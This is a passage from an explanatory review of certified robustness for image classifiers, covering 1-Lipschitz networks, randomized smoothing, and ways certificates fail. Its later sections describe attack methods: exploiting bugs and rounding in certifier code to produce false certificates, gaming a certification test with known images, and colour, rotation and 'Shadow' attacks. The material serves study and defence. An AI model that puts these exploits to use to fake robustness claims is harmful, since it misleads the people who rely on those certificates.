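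Computing the exponential of a large matrix takes a lot of computation, but the updates in training a large model are small enough to approximate it. LipNeXt approximates the exponential of the update A by I + A + A²/2 when the square root of the sum of A's squared entries is below 0.05, and adds terms for larger updates. For a 2-by-2 rotation, this approximation stretches lengths by less than 2 parts in 10 million per step. These errors accumulate, so LipNeXt resets W to the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass through the training data. Leaving out the reset lowers certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 from 73.2% to 72.3%.

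Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent optimiser for convolution filters. Hu and colleagues prove that the simplest filters, which act on one channel (one of the parallel feature maps in a layer) and wrap around the image edges, preserve length only if exactly one entry is non-zero and that entry is 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign.

LipNeXt therefore uses shifts in place of convolutions. In each block, one sixteenth of the channels move by one pixel in each of the four directions, and orthogonal matrices mix the channels. Without the shifts, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images ("clean accuracy") drops from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel lowers it to 79.0%, perhaps because information about the features' original positions is lost. The design also avoids attention, the central operation of transformers, which has no finite Lipschitz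 constant.

These choices make much larger models practical. On one machine with eight H100 processors, a LipNeXt model with a billion parameters takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet. BRONet, a 2025 network built from BRO layers, takes 10.5 minutes with only 86 million parameters. Part of LipNeXt's speed comes from 16-bit arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors. The proof assumes exactly orthogonal matrices, so it does not cover those errors.

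### Activation functions and what they can express

ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it maps every negative value to zero, which erases the differences between them. It also zeroes the gradient at those values during backpropagation. Orthogonal layers preserve length, so in a network that alternates them with ReLU, any shrinkage of differences or gradients comes from ReLU.

Limiting every layer to a Lipschitz constant of 1 can weaken a ReLU network's certificates, even when the function it computes is already 1-Lipschitz. For example, a ReLU network can compute |x|, which has constant 1, as max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). The layer that turns x into (x, −x) has constant √2, and so does the layer that adds the two results, so multiplying the layer constants gives a bound of 2. Scaling both layers down to constant 1 halves the output to |x|/2, which shrinks the certificates. Brau and colleagues credit Anil,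 Lucas and Grosse (2019) with the general result that plain ReLU networks with layers constrained in this way cannot represent the absolute value while preserving the length of the gradient.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups. With groups of two, (0.2, 0.6) becomes (0.6, 0.2). Reordering the values doesn't change the length of the gradient. The researchers proved that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any single-output Lipschitz function as closely as desired. The proof is for layers constrained in ℓ∞ and doesn't carry over directly to the ℓ2 constraint that the certificates use.

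ReLU is sufficient if the layers have shortcuts that add the input back to the output. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz networks of this kind, called residual networks, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded, closed region. The SLL formula gives some intuition for why the shortcut helps. With one coordinate, θ = 1 and b = 0, it becomes x − 2 · max(x, 0) = −|x|, so a ReLU layer with a shortcut can compute a negative absolute value with a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. Brau and colleagues describe the question as open for functions with several outputs, such as a list of class scores.

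LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of its channels and leaves the rest unchanged. This is closely related to GroupSort, because sorting a pair is the same as rotating it by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one coordinate and rotating back. The choice between them matters little in practice. Sorting pairs gives 72.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, compared with 73.2% for LipNeXt's default.

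### Training for large margins

The most direct way to enlarge a 1-Lipschitz network's margins is to train it with the hinge loss

max(0, √2 · ε − M),

where ε is the target radius and M is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. For ε = 36/255 the target margin is about 0.20. An image with a margin of 0.15 has a loss of 0.05, and one with a margin of 0.30 has no loss and no further influence on training.

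Tsuzuku and colleagues use a smoother version that lowers the correct class's score by an offset before applying the usual cross-entropy loss. A low loss then requires the correct class's score to exceed every other score by more than the offset. Prach and Lampert later added a temperature that divides the scores. Raising it improves certified accuracy at large radii but reduces clean accuracy.

GloRo turns certification into a classification problem by adding an extra class for "not certified". This class's score is the runner-up's score plus √2 · ε · L, where ε is the certification radius and L is the network's Lipschitz constant. If the two highest scores of a 1-Lipschitz network are 0.60 and 0.40 and ε is 36/255, the extra class scores 0.5997. That is below 0.60, so the network's original prediction is certified at that radius.

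Later losses distribute the network's limited margin more selectively. EMMA, the loss used in LipNeXt, requires the full margin against the closest competing class rather than against all classes equally. BRONet's loss puts less weight on images whose margin is already well above the target.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Hu and colleagues report the following CIFAR-10 results. "Generated data" means extra training images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

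| Model | Parameters | Generated data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

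Training on generated data raises the certified accuracy of the same 256-million-parameter model by 6.0 points at radius 36/255 and by 11.6 points at 108/255. Without generated data, the larger LipNeXt model has better clean accuracy than the smaller one but certifies fewer images at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset.

Increasing a network's size raises clean accuracy much more than certified accuracy at larger radii. The 512-million-parameter model has more than seven times as many parameters as BRONet. It beats BRONet by 5.5 points on clean images but by only 1.3 points in certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255.

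On ImageNet, a LipNeXt model with two billion parameters reaches 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. BRONet, trained with generated data, reaches 40.7% certified accuracy at the same radius with 86 million parameters. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt model for radius 1, which reaches 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. They compare it with LiResNet, an earlier 1-Lipschitz network, which reaches 18.8% clean accuracy and 14.2% certified accuracy.

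### More parameters or more data

To study size more systematically, Hu and colleagues trained models for radius 1 on 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With 32 layers, doubling the width from 1,024 to 2,048 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 26.2%, and doubling it again raised it to 30.0%. Each doubling roughly quadruples the number of parameters, and accuracy was still rising with width at a billion parameters. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 32 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but going to 128 layers raised it only to 26.8%.

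More training data also helps, but large gains require much more of it. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows almost linearly with the logarithm of the training set's size. Brau and colleagues put the gain at about 5 percentage points per doubling, so a gain of 20 points would take 16 times as much data.

Prach and Lampert suggest an explanation based on the distance from a test image to its nearest training image, which also shrinks about linearly with the logarithm of the number of training images. If a network certifies a test image more easily when a training image is close, each doubling of the training set brings at best a constant improvement. By the same reasoning, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would be very robust with enough data, but they consider that amount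 unattainable.

### Does the constraint itself cost accuracy?

Critics point out that 1-Lipschitz networks underfit even moderately difficult datasets. The best clean accuracy in the ImageNet results above is 57.0%, while the ordinary classifier used in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reaches 81.35%.

Defenders of the constraint reply that it rules out very little. Béthune and colleagues proved that a 1-Lipschitz score function can represent almost any two-class boundary, and approximation theorems for GroupSort and residual networks show that practical architectures can come close to any such function. Defenders therefore attribute the loss of accuracy to how large a margin the user chooses to demand.

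The two ImageNet models support the defenders' account of the trade-off. Both are 1-Lipschitz and have two billion parameters, and they differ mainly in the target radius used in training. Clean accuracy is 57.0% with a target radius of about 0.21 and 41.0% with a radius of 1.5. Both models have the same Lipschitz constraint, so it cannot explain the 16-point difference in accuracy. Prach and Lampert likewise obtained either high accuracy or high certified accuracy from the same setup by changing one parameter of the loss.

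The theorems don't explain the remaining 24 points between 57.0% and 81.35%. They prove only that a suitable function exists. Training may not find it, and its margins may be too small to be useful. Part of the gap may come from the 0.21 target, the missing attention layers, or differences in training data. Training a 1-Lipschitz ImageNet model for clean accuracy alone, on the same data as an unconstrained one, would separate these causes. So far, the evidence is that the constraint need not reduce accuracy in principle, but networks built to satisfy it still do worse on ImageNet.

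### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing obtains a Lipschitz bound without constraining the network. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If two images are close together, the distributions of their noisy copies overlap heavily, so the share of copies assigned to each class can't differ much between the two images, however erratic the network is.

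Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the majority answer cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Brau and colleagues derive this from the margin theorem. If the score of each class is Φ⁻¹ of its probability, each score separately has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. For separately bounded scores the margin is divided by 2L, here 2/σ, and the result is Cohen's radius.

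Suppose σ = 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph "cat". If we treat the other 10% as one rival class, the radius simplifies to σ · Φ⁻¹(0.9), or about 0.64. A radius of 1 requires 97.7% agreement with σ = 0.5 but only 84.1% with σ = 1. More noise gives a larger radius for the same agreement, but it makes the pictures harder to recognise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports that a smoothed ImageNet classifier's clean accuracy is 74.4% with σ = 0.5 and 56.0% with σ = 1.

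The true probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates a lower limit for p₁ from a sample of noisy copies, usually with 99.9% confidence. The sample size caps the certified radius. Even if all 10,000 copies in a sample agree, the lower limit is about 0.9993, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is at most 1.60. With 100,000 copies the cap rises to only about 1.91. This is why the classifier with σ = 0.5 certifies no images at radius 2, although it certifies 34.8% at radius 1.5.

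Hu and colleagues argue that a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. But lowering that chance to one in a million only reduces the largest radius that smoothing can certify with 10,000 noisy copies from 1.60 to about 1.50.

Computing time is a more serious drawback. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 copies each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image. A 1-Lipschitz network needs only one pass per image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the passes that smoothing needs by approximating the network as linear near the input, but the resulting radius is only as reliable as that approximation.

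The theorem holds for any classifier, but an ordinary one classifies noisy copies of an image inconsistently, so its certified radii are tiny. The classifier must therefore be trained on noisy images, or a denoiser must clean each copy first. Many recent systems use a pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser.

### Smoothing and 1-Lipschitz networks at radius 1

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026) describes smoothing and 1-Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches to ℓ2 certificates. On ImageNet at radius 1, smoothing is far ahead of LipNeXt, a 1-Lipschitz network that reaches 22.4%.

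Lei and colleagues train a single network to give similar internal representations to clean and noisy versions of an image, so they don't need a separate denoiser. Their method certifies 51.2% of 500 test images, using 100,000 noisy copies and 1 minute 41 seconds per image. A smaller version certifies 45.2% and needs 6 seconds for 10,000 copies. A denoising method in their comparison certifies 38.4% and takes 52 minutes per image, so more computation doesn't guarantee a better result.

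*Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports 52.4% for an off-the-shelf denoiser and classifier with σ = 0.5. Its own method chooses a noise level for each image and certifies that choice too. After fine-tuning, the method certifies 48.0% at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2, where the fixed σ of 0.5 certifies nothing.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) report the highest certified accuracy, 64% at radius 1 with 79% clean accuracy, in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They train the classifier on the denoiser's most damaging errors. However, they tested only 100 images, so sampling error alone makes any value between about 54% and 73% plausible, and the result may not be much better than the other systems' 51.2% and 52.4%.

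Smoothing also leads on ImageNet at the small radius of 36/255, about 0.14. LipNeXt certifies 41.2% there, while the off-the-shelf system certifies 64.4% at radius 0.5 and therefore at least 64.4% at 36/255. The gap is narrower on CIFAR-10, where Lei and colleagues certify 61.4% of 500 images at radius 0.5 and LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at the smaller radius of 108/255, about 0.42.

Some of smoothing's lead may come from pretraining rather than from the method. The off-the-shelf system combines a pretrained denoiser with 552 million parameters and a pretrained classifier with 305 million. LipNeXt can't reuse such models because their layers aren't 1-Lipschitz. Its ImageNet versions were also trained without generated images. Hu and colleagues leave training on large collections of captioned images to future work.

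## When can a certificate be false?

A certificate is false if some input within its radius gets a different answer. The margin theorem rules this out for exact real numbers, but as Brau and colleagues point out, the certifier in use is a program. It may rely on an estimated Lipschitz constant, rounded numbers and buggy code. In the ordinary models researchers have checked, correcting these errors changes the share of certified answers by less than a percentage point. In models built to exploit the errors, most or all certificates can be false.

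### Underestimating the Lipschitz constant

The certified radius is the margin divided by L√2. If the true L is 1.10 and the program uses 1.00, every radius is 10% too large. For a margin of 0.20, the program reports a radius of 0.141, while the theorem proves only 0.129. The reported certificate is unproved but may still be true, because the nearest input with a different answer may be more than 0.141 away.

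Unless a network is 1-Lipschitz by construction, the program has to estimate each layer's largest singular value, usually with the power method. This method starts from a random vector v, multiplies it by the layer's weight matrix W and then by Wᵀ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most. The estimate is the factor by which W stretches the current v. Since W stretches no vector by more than its largest singular value, the estimate approaches the true value from below.

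Suppose W multiplies the first coordinate by 1.10 and leaves the second unchanged. If power iteration starts from v = (0.1, 1), its estimate of W's spectral norm is 1.001 at first, 1.032 after ten rounds and 1.096 after twenty. The estimate stays at 1.00 if v starts at (0, 1), though a random start almost never hits such a vector exactly.

*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) measured the power method's shortfall on 100 large random matrices. On average, the estimate was 3.3% too low after 10 rounds and 0.14% too low after 100. These errors multiply through a network. Over 32 layers, a 0.14% shortfall per layer inflates the certified radius by about 4.6%, and a 3.3% shortfall nearly triples it. The number of rounds therefore matters for networks such as LiResNet, for which *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness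 Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) uses the power method.

### Bounding the constant from above

Delattre and colleagues introduced Gram iteration, which approaches a matrix's largest singular value from above. It uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, which is never smaller than the largest singular value. Each iteration replaces the matrix W with WᵀW, which squares every singular value, so the largest one increasingly dominates the norm. After t iterations, the 2ᵗ-th root of the norm is an upper bound on the original matrix's largest singular value.

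For the matrix in the example, the bound is 1.487 at first, 1.154 after two replacements and 1.102 after four. Stopping early overstates L, so the radius is smaller than necessary but still valid. On the random matrices, ten iterations left an error below 0.001% and took 1.8 milliseconds, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for 100 rounds of the power method.

The bound must also apply to the operation that the network performs. The version of Gram iteration for convolutions assumes that filters wrap around the image edges, whereas most networks pad the edges with zeros. For one layer of ResNet18, a common image network, Delattre and colleagues list 4.39 from Gram iteration and 4.41 from the power method applied to the zero-padded layer. Since the power method approaches the true value from below, 4.39 is slightly too low to be a bound for the zero-padded layer.

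### Errors in the GloRo code

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examines the reference code for GloRo, the method that adds an extra class for "not certified". Besides relying on the power method, the code had two bugs and a rounding problem.

The first bug is in the power method's rescaling step. To avoid dividing by zero, the code divides the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹. This is harmless for weights of ordinary size. But if a layer's weights are so small that the vector's length falls well below 10⁻⁹, the rescaled vector has length much less than 1, and the code underestimates L.

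Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and reached 98.45% accuracy. They then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. This left the network's answers and true robustness essentially unchanged, but made the computed Lipschitz constants tiny. The code computed a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Within that radius, the researchers found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified images, so at most 1,318 of the 10,000 test images (13.2%) could be robust.

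The second bug concerns ties. The extra class should get the highest score that any rival of the winning class could reach within the radius. But the code leaves out every class tied for the top score, not just the winner, when it computes this value. If all the scores are equal, no rivals remain and the extra class scores minus infinity. The code then certifies the answer at every radius, although the input lies on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such an input by adjusting an image until all its scores are zero. This attack worked on models for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures.

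The rounding problem arises with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, near the lower limit of ordinary 32-bit numbers. The computed Lipschitz constant becomes 0, so the code certifies every answer at every radius.

All three failures occur only with an unusual model or input. They matter most when the person who supplies the model benefits from a high score, such as someone who posts a supposedly robust model online.

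### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about programs. They proved that whenever the program certifies an answer at radius ε, every input within ε gets the same answer. The proof is about the certifier rather than any particular network, so it doesn't become harder as networks grow.

The program bounds each layer's constant by Gram iteration, using exact fractions. To keep the fractions short, it cuts each matrix entry to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error. It computes upper bounds on square roots by repeatedly replacing a guess r for √x with the average of r and x/r. For √2, this gives 2, 1.5, 1.4167, 1.41422 and so on. It certifies an answer only if the top class's lead over each other class is strictly greater than ε times the Lipschitz bound for that pair.

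For models trained normally with GloRo, the new program certifies nearly as many answers as the original code. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the new program certifies 95.74% of the answers and the original 95.76%. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141, the figures are 46.12% and 46.42%. The new program could not confirm the other 0.30 points of CIFAR-10 certificates, but they may still be true.

The proof assumes that the network calculates with exact real numbers, but a real network rounds its scores, so a certificate could be false. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and its CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of just 57.7%. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for the MNIST model and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 model, after which certifying an answer takes about 8 milliseconds.

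### Rounding errors

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so adding 0.00000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed that an attacker can exploit such rounding errors. They began with linear classifiers, whose certified radius is exactly the distance to the decision boundary, so any overestimate makes the certificate false. Their attack moves an input straight towards the boundary by the certified radius, then tries many neighbouring floating-point values.

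On random linear classifiers, the attack falsified up to about 50% of certificates when ordinary software, which can round down, measured the length of the change. The rate was about 5% when a guaranteed upper limit on the length had to stay within the radius. For linear classifiers trained on MNIST, the highest rates under these two methods were 23% and 0.16%, respectively.

These rates include every violation, however small. In one MNIST example, the rounding error was in the 13th decimal place. Jin and colleagues also constructed a linear classifier whose radius was off by about 1,000, using inputs in the billions and weights of a few billionths. That radius is above 10¹⁶, so the relative error is about one part in ten trillion.

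The attack also worked on a program that verifies ordinary neural networks. The researchers moved each image in steps of 0.00001 until the network's prediction changed, then ran the verifier at exactly that distance. The verifier wrongly confirmed robustness for 1,531 of 9,671 images (15.8%). Since the prediction had not changed one step earlier, these cases show an error of only about 0.00001.

Subtracting a small constant from every radius does not always prevent false certificates, because the size of the error depends on the model and the input. Jin and colleagues could still attack some linear classifiers after subtracting 0.1. They propose interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. When they used the lower limit as the radius, the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers fell to zero.

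In a 1-Lipschitz network, later layers don't amplify the rounding errors of earlier ones. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, estimate these errors at about 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. In a network with 32 layers of 3,072 values each, if every value were off by that amount in the worst direction, the list of scores would move by about 0.00002. Certifying an image at radius 36/255 requires a margin of about 0.20, which is about 10,000 times as much.

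### Reduced precision in large models

Rounding errors are much larger in 16-bit arithmetic. Voráček and Hein put them at about 10⁻⁴ in half precision, a common 16-bit format. The same worst-case sum is then about 0.18, nearly the whole margin. Most of the errors would cancel in practice, but a proof has to cover the worst case.

Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with even fewer significant digits. Between 0.5 and 1, its numbers are 1/256 apart. Rounding to this format turns the rotation matrix [0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6] into roughly [0.6016, −0.8008; 0.8008, 0.6016], which stretches every change by 0.16%. Thirty-two such layers would stretch a change by about 5%. In a large matrix, some entries round up and others down, so the effect on a real network may be smaller.

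Hu and colleagues don't bound these errors. But even if LipNeXt's radii were 5% too large, correcting them would lower its best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 by only about 0.7 points, assuming accuracy falls linearly between that radius and 72/255. It would be safer to compute the scores in higher precision and use upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of the stored, rounded weights. The certificate would then apply to the higher-precision network, and a 16-bit copy could still give different answers near the decision boundary.

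### Sampling and rounding in randomized smoothing

A smoothed certificate can be false even if the program has no errors, because it relies on a random sample. An unlucky sample can put the lower limit on the most common answer's share above the true share, which makes the radius too large. The probability of this is usually at most 0.1%. A false certificate is even less likely, because an overstated radius may still contain no input with a different answer.

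The 0.1% applies to each certificate separately. With 500 independently certified images, the chance of at least one misleading sample can be as high as 39%. An error probability of 0.0002% per certificate is enough for 99.9% confidence in all 500 at once. The 0.1% limit also assumes a single run per image. Repeating the procedure with fresh noise and keeping the largest radius increases the chance of error with every run. By contrast, an underestimated L in a 1-Lipschitz network affects every input, and no stated probability accounts for it.

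Rounding can make a smoothing certificate false, because the theorem allows any base classifier, including one whose output depends on the last digits of a number. Voráček and Hein built such a classifier for a single number, using a = 210/255. It subtracts a from the input, adds a back, and answers 1 if the result equals the input exactly. The answer would always be 1 in exact arithmetic, but floating-point rounding often changes the result, though hardly ever when the input came from adding noise to a. Nearly all noisy copies of a therefore get the answer 1, and smoothing certifies that answer for every input within 1.26 of a. The input 0 is only 0.82 from a, but 46% of its noisy copies get the answer 1, so the majority answer there is 0.

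Voráček and Hein extended the idea to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, sorted into two classes. Their classifier has a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3, even though every image has an adversarial example within distance 1. They warn that a company could use this trick to pass a certification test if it knew the test images in advance.

Their repair uses random integers to draw the noisy pixel values directly as whole colour levels, which avoids the uncontrolled rounding. In the single-number example, it certifies a radius of only 0.6, less than the distance to 0. They compared the repaired and standard procedures on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, using 500 test images at four noise levels. Certified accuracy differed by at most 0.4 percentage points, or two images.

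## Why does the guarantee not cover changes that leave the meaning intact?

Even a correct certificate covers only inputs within its radius, and many changes that people hardly notice move an image much further. Slightly brightening a photograph, rotating it by a few degrees or shifting it by one pixel leaves its meaning intact but can be a large change in ℓ2 distance. Outside the radius, the margin theorem only limits how fast the scores can change, so the model may give a different answer.

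A semantic attack exploits this gap by changing the input in a way that makes the model err but leaves the meaning intact for a person. The change may be large in the chosen distance. In text, a paraphrase can be such an attack.

### How far one grey level moves an image

A tiny change to every value can add up to a large ℓ2 length. Brightening every value by one level out of 255 makes no visible difference, but the change has length √d/255, where d is the number of values. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 150,528 values, the length is 1.52, which is outside a certificate of radius 1. On CIFAR-10 the length is 0.217, which is outside a certificate of radius 36/255 (0.141).

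Changing a small part of the image can be enough to reach a length of 36/255. If n values change by one level each, the length of the change is √n/255, so 1,296 values are enough. That is under 1% of the values in the larger image, or every color value in a patch of about 21 by 21 pixels.

Image files store pixel values as whole levels, so the smallest uniform brightening is one level. A 1-Lipschitz classifier would need a margin above 2.15 to cover that change at 224 by 224 pixels. On CIFAR-10, the best LipNeXt model certifies 68.6% of test images at radius 72/255 (0.282), which covers a uniform brightening of one level but not two.

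More visible edits are much longer, as these examples show:

| Change | ℓ2 length at 32 × 32 | ℓ2 length at 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten every value by 1 level | 0.217 | 1.52 |
| Brighten every value by 10 levels | 2.17 | 15.2 |
| Shift a picture with a black left half and a white right half by one pixel | 9.8 | 25.9 |
| Recolour a plain red picture (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) green (0.2, 0.8, 0.2) | 27.2 | 190 |

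The one-pixel shift produces a large distance because a whole column of pixels turns from white to black. In the smaller picture, 96 values each change by 1, so the distance is √96, or about 9.8. This is almost 70 times the radius of 36/255, although the original and shifted pictures show the same two halves.

### Outside the radius, the answer may still be right

Leaving the certified ball removes the proof, but it doesn't mean that the model errs. Consider two classifiers for pictures with only two pixels, which answer by the sign of a single score:

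f(x) = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and g(x) = (x₁ + x₂ − 0.8)/√2.

The score f compares the two pixels, while the score g measures their total brightness. Both scores are 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2. At the picture (0.6, 0.4), both scores equal 0.141, so both classifiers have a certified radius of 0.141, which is also the exact distance to their decision boundaries.

Darkening both pixels by 0.2 is a change of length 0.283, twice the certified radius. The score f stays at 0.141, and no uniform darkening can change it. But g falls to −0.141, so the second classifier's answer changes. The two classifiers have the same Lipschitz constant and the same certified radius at this picture, so you can't tell from either number how a classifier will respond to darkening.

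The same is true of large networks. For a 224 by 224 image brightened by ten levels, the guarantee allows the gap between a 1-Lipschitz network's two highest scores to shrink by up to 21.5. The gap may shrink by that much or not at all, depending on which patterns the network responds to. Determining the actual change requires an experiment or a different kind of proof.

### Colour shifts

*Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) defines a semantic adversarial example as a modified image in which a person sees the same object as before but the model gives a different answer. Nobody can compute what a person sees, so researchers choose a type of change that they expect people to ignore. Hosseini and Poovendran chose changes in colour, because people tend to name objects by shape.

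Their attack describes each pixel by its hue, its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (the largest of its red, green and blue components). It adds one random amount to the hue of every pixel and another to the saturation, and leaves the value unchanged. It makes up to 1,000 tries with new amounts, stopping when the model makes a mistake. The first try changes only the hue, and later tries allow increasingly large changes in saturation.

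On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced the accuracy of VGG16, an ordinary image network, from 93.6% to 5.7%. A single try was enough for more than 14% of the images. The accuracy of a network that Madry and colleagues had trained to resist small pixel changes fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. Training VGG16 on randomly colour-shifted images helped much more, giving 69.1% accuracy under attack and 89.9% on unaltered images. Hosseini and Poovendran expect that such a network would still be vulnerable to other semantic changes.

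The 5.7% is accuracy against the worst of up to 1,000 recolourings, so it doesn't describe how the network handles a typical recoloured photograph. It also depends on the assumption that people still recognise every image. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing such attacks on people, tests this assumption for several colour-based attacks, including this one, using online participants screened for colour-blindness.

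### Rotations and translations

Two images can look alike and still be far apart in ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance, although images that are close enough in either do look alike. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) make this point in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* and test it with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. Their strongest attack tries every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, which makes 775 per image. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them.

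| Dataset and training | Unaltered images | One random change | Worst of 775 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, against ℓ∞ attacks | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, against ℓ∞ attacks | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

Training against small pixel changes gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST it made the network more vulnerable.

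Turning or shifting an image can push part of it out of the frame, which might explain the errors. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues surrounded the images with a black border wide enough to keep the whole image in view, and trained new models on the bordered images. Worst-case accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

The method of attack also mattered. Following the gradient works well for finding harmful pixel changes, but when used to choose rotations and shifts, it left the ordinary CIFAR-10 model at 62.7% accuracy. Trying ten random combinations of rotation and shift reduced accuracy to 20.1%, so testing only with gradients would have badly overestimated the model's robustness.

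The paper's best defence trains on the worst of ten random transformations of each image, then takes a majority vote over several transformed copies at test time. It raised worst-case accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. These results are empirical, not certified, although other methods can certify a model against rotations directly.

### Certified models under brightness and weather changes

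The networks in these older experiments had no certificates. There seem to be no published tests of 1-Lipschitz networks under colour shifts or rotations, so the closest evidence comes from other kinds of certified model.

*CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of methods that train networks to have ℓ∞ certificates, includes a test on handwritten digits with 15 kinds of corruption that were absent from training. Compared with ordinary training, certified training improved accuracy on many of the corruptions but failed on changes in brightness. It usually raised or lowered accuracy by a large amount, depending on the corruption. The networks with the highest certified accuracy were not reliably the most accurate on corrupted digits.

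The brightness failure is notable because ℓ∞ certificates handle uniform brightening much better than ℓ2 certificates do. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, one of the two used in this test, covers brightening every pixel by 25 levels. If a network correctly certified the original digit but misclassifies the brightened one, the corruption must have changed some pixel value by more than the certified radius.

Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, measured the average certified radius of randomized smoothing on altered CIFAR-10 images, counting wrong answers as zero. Fog, frost, snow, and changes in brightness and contrast reduced the average by up to about 55%. Networks with empirical defences kept high accuracy on these images, so the images were not simply too hard to recognise.

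Sun and colleagues then added regular wave patterns to the images, each with an ℓ2 length of 4. The average certified radius fell below 0.3 for all three training methods when the pattern varied slowly across the image, but stayed high when the pattern was fine-grained. As with the two-pixel classifiers, the direction of the change mattered as well as its length. Training on images altered with both slow and fine patterns improved the average radius on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by 18.3% over other training methods.

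### Attacked images with large certificates

An attack that only makes the model err may leave the image close to the decision boundary, where its certified radius is tiny, so a cautious user could reject the image. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) therefore looked for altered images that the model misclassifies and also certifies with a large radius.

The "Shadow Attack" allows a change of any ℓ2 length but penalises features that people would notice: abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large overall shifts in colour, and unequal changes to red, green and blue. The result is a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas. Against a smoothed classifier, the attack searches for a pattern that makes the noisy copies of the image agree on a wrong class, because strong agreement produces a large certified radius.

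The attack produced a misclassified version of every image tested. A stricter form of the attack, which changes red, green and blue by the same amount, succeeded on 98.5%. In one case, the classifier labelled most noisy copies of a black swan photograph "hook". The table gives the mean certified radii at each noise level σ.

| Dataset | σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
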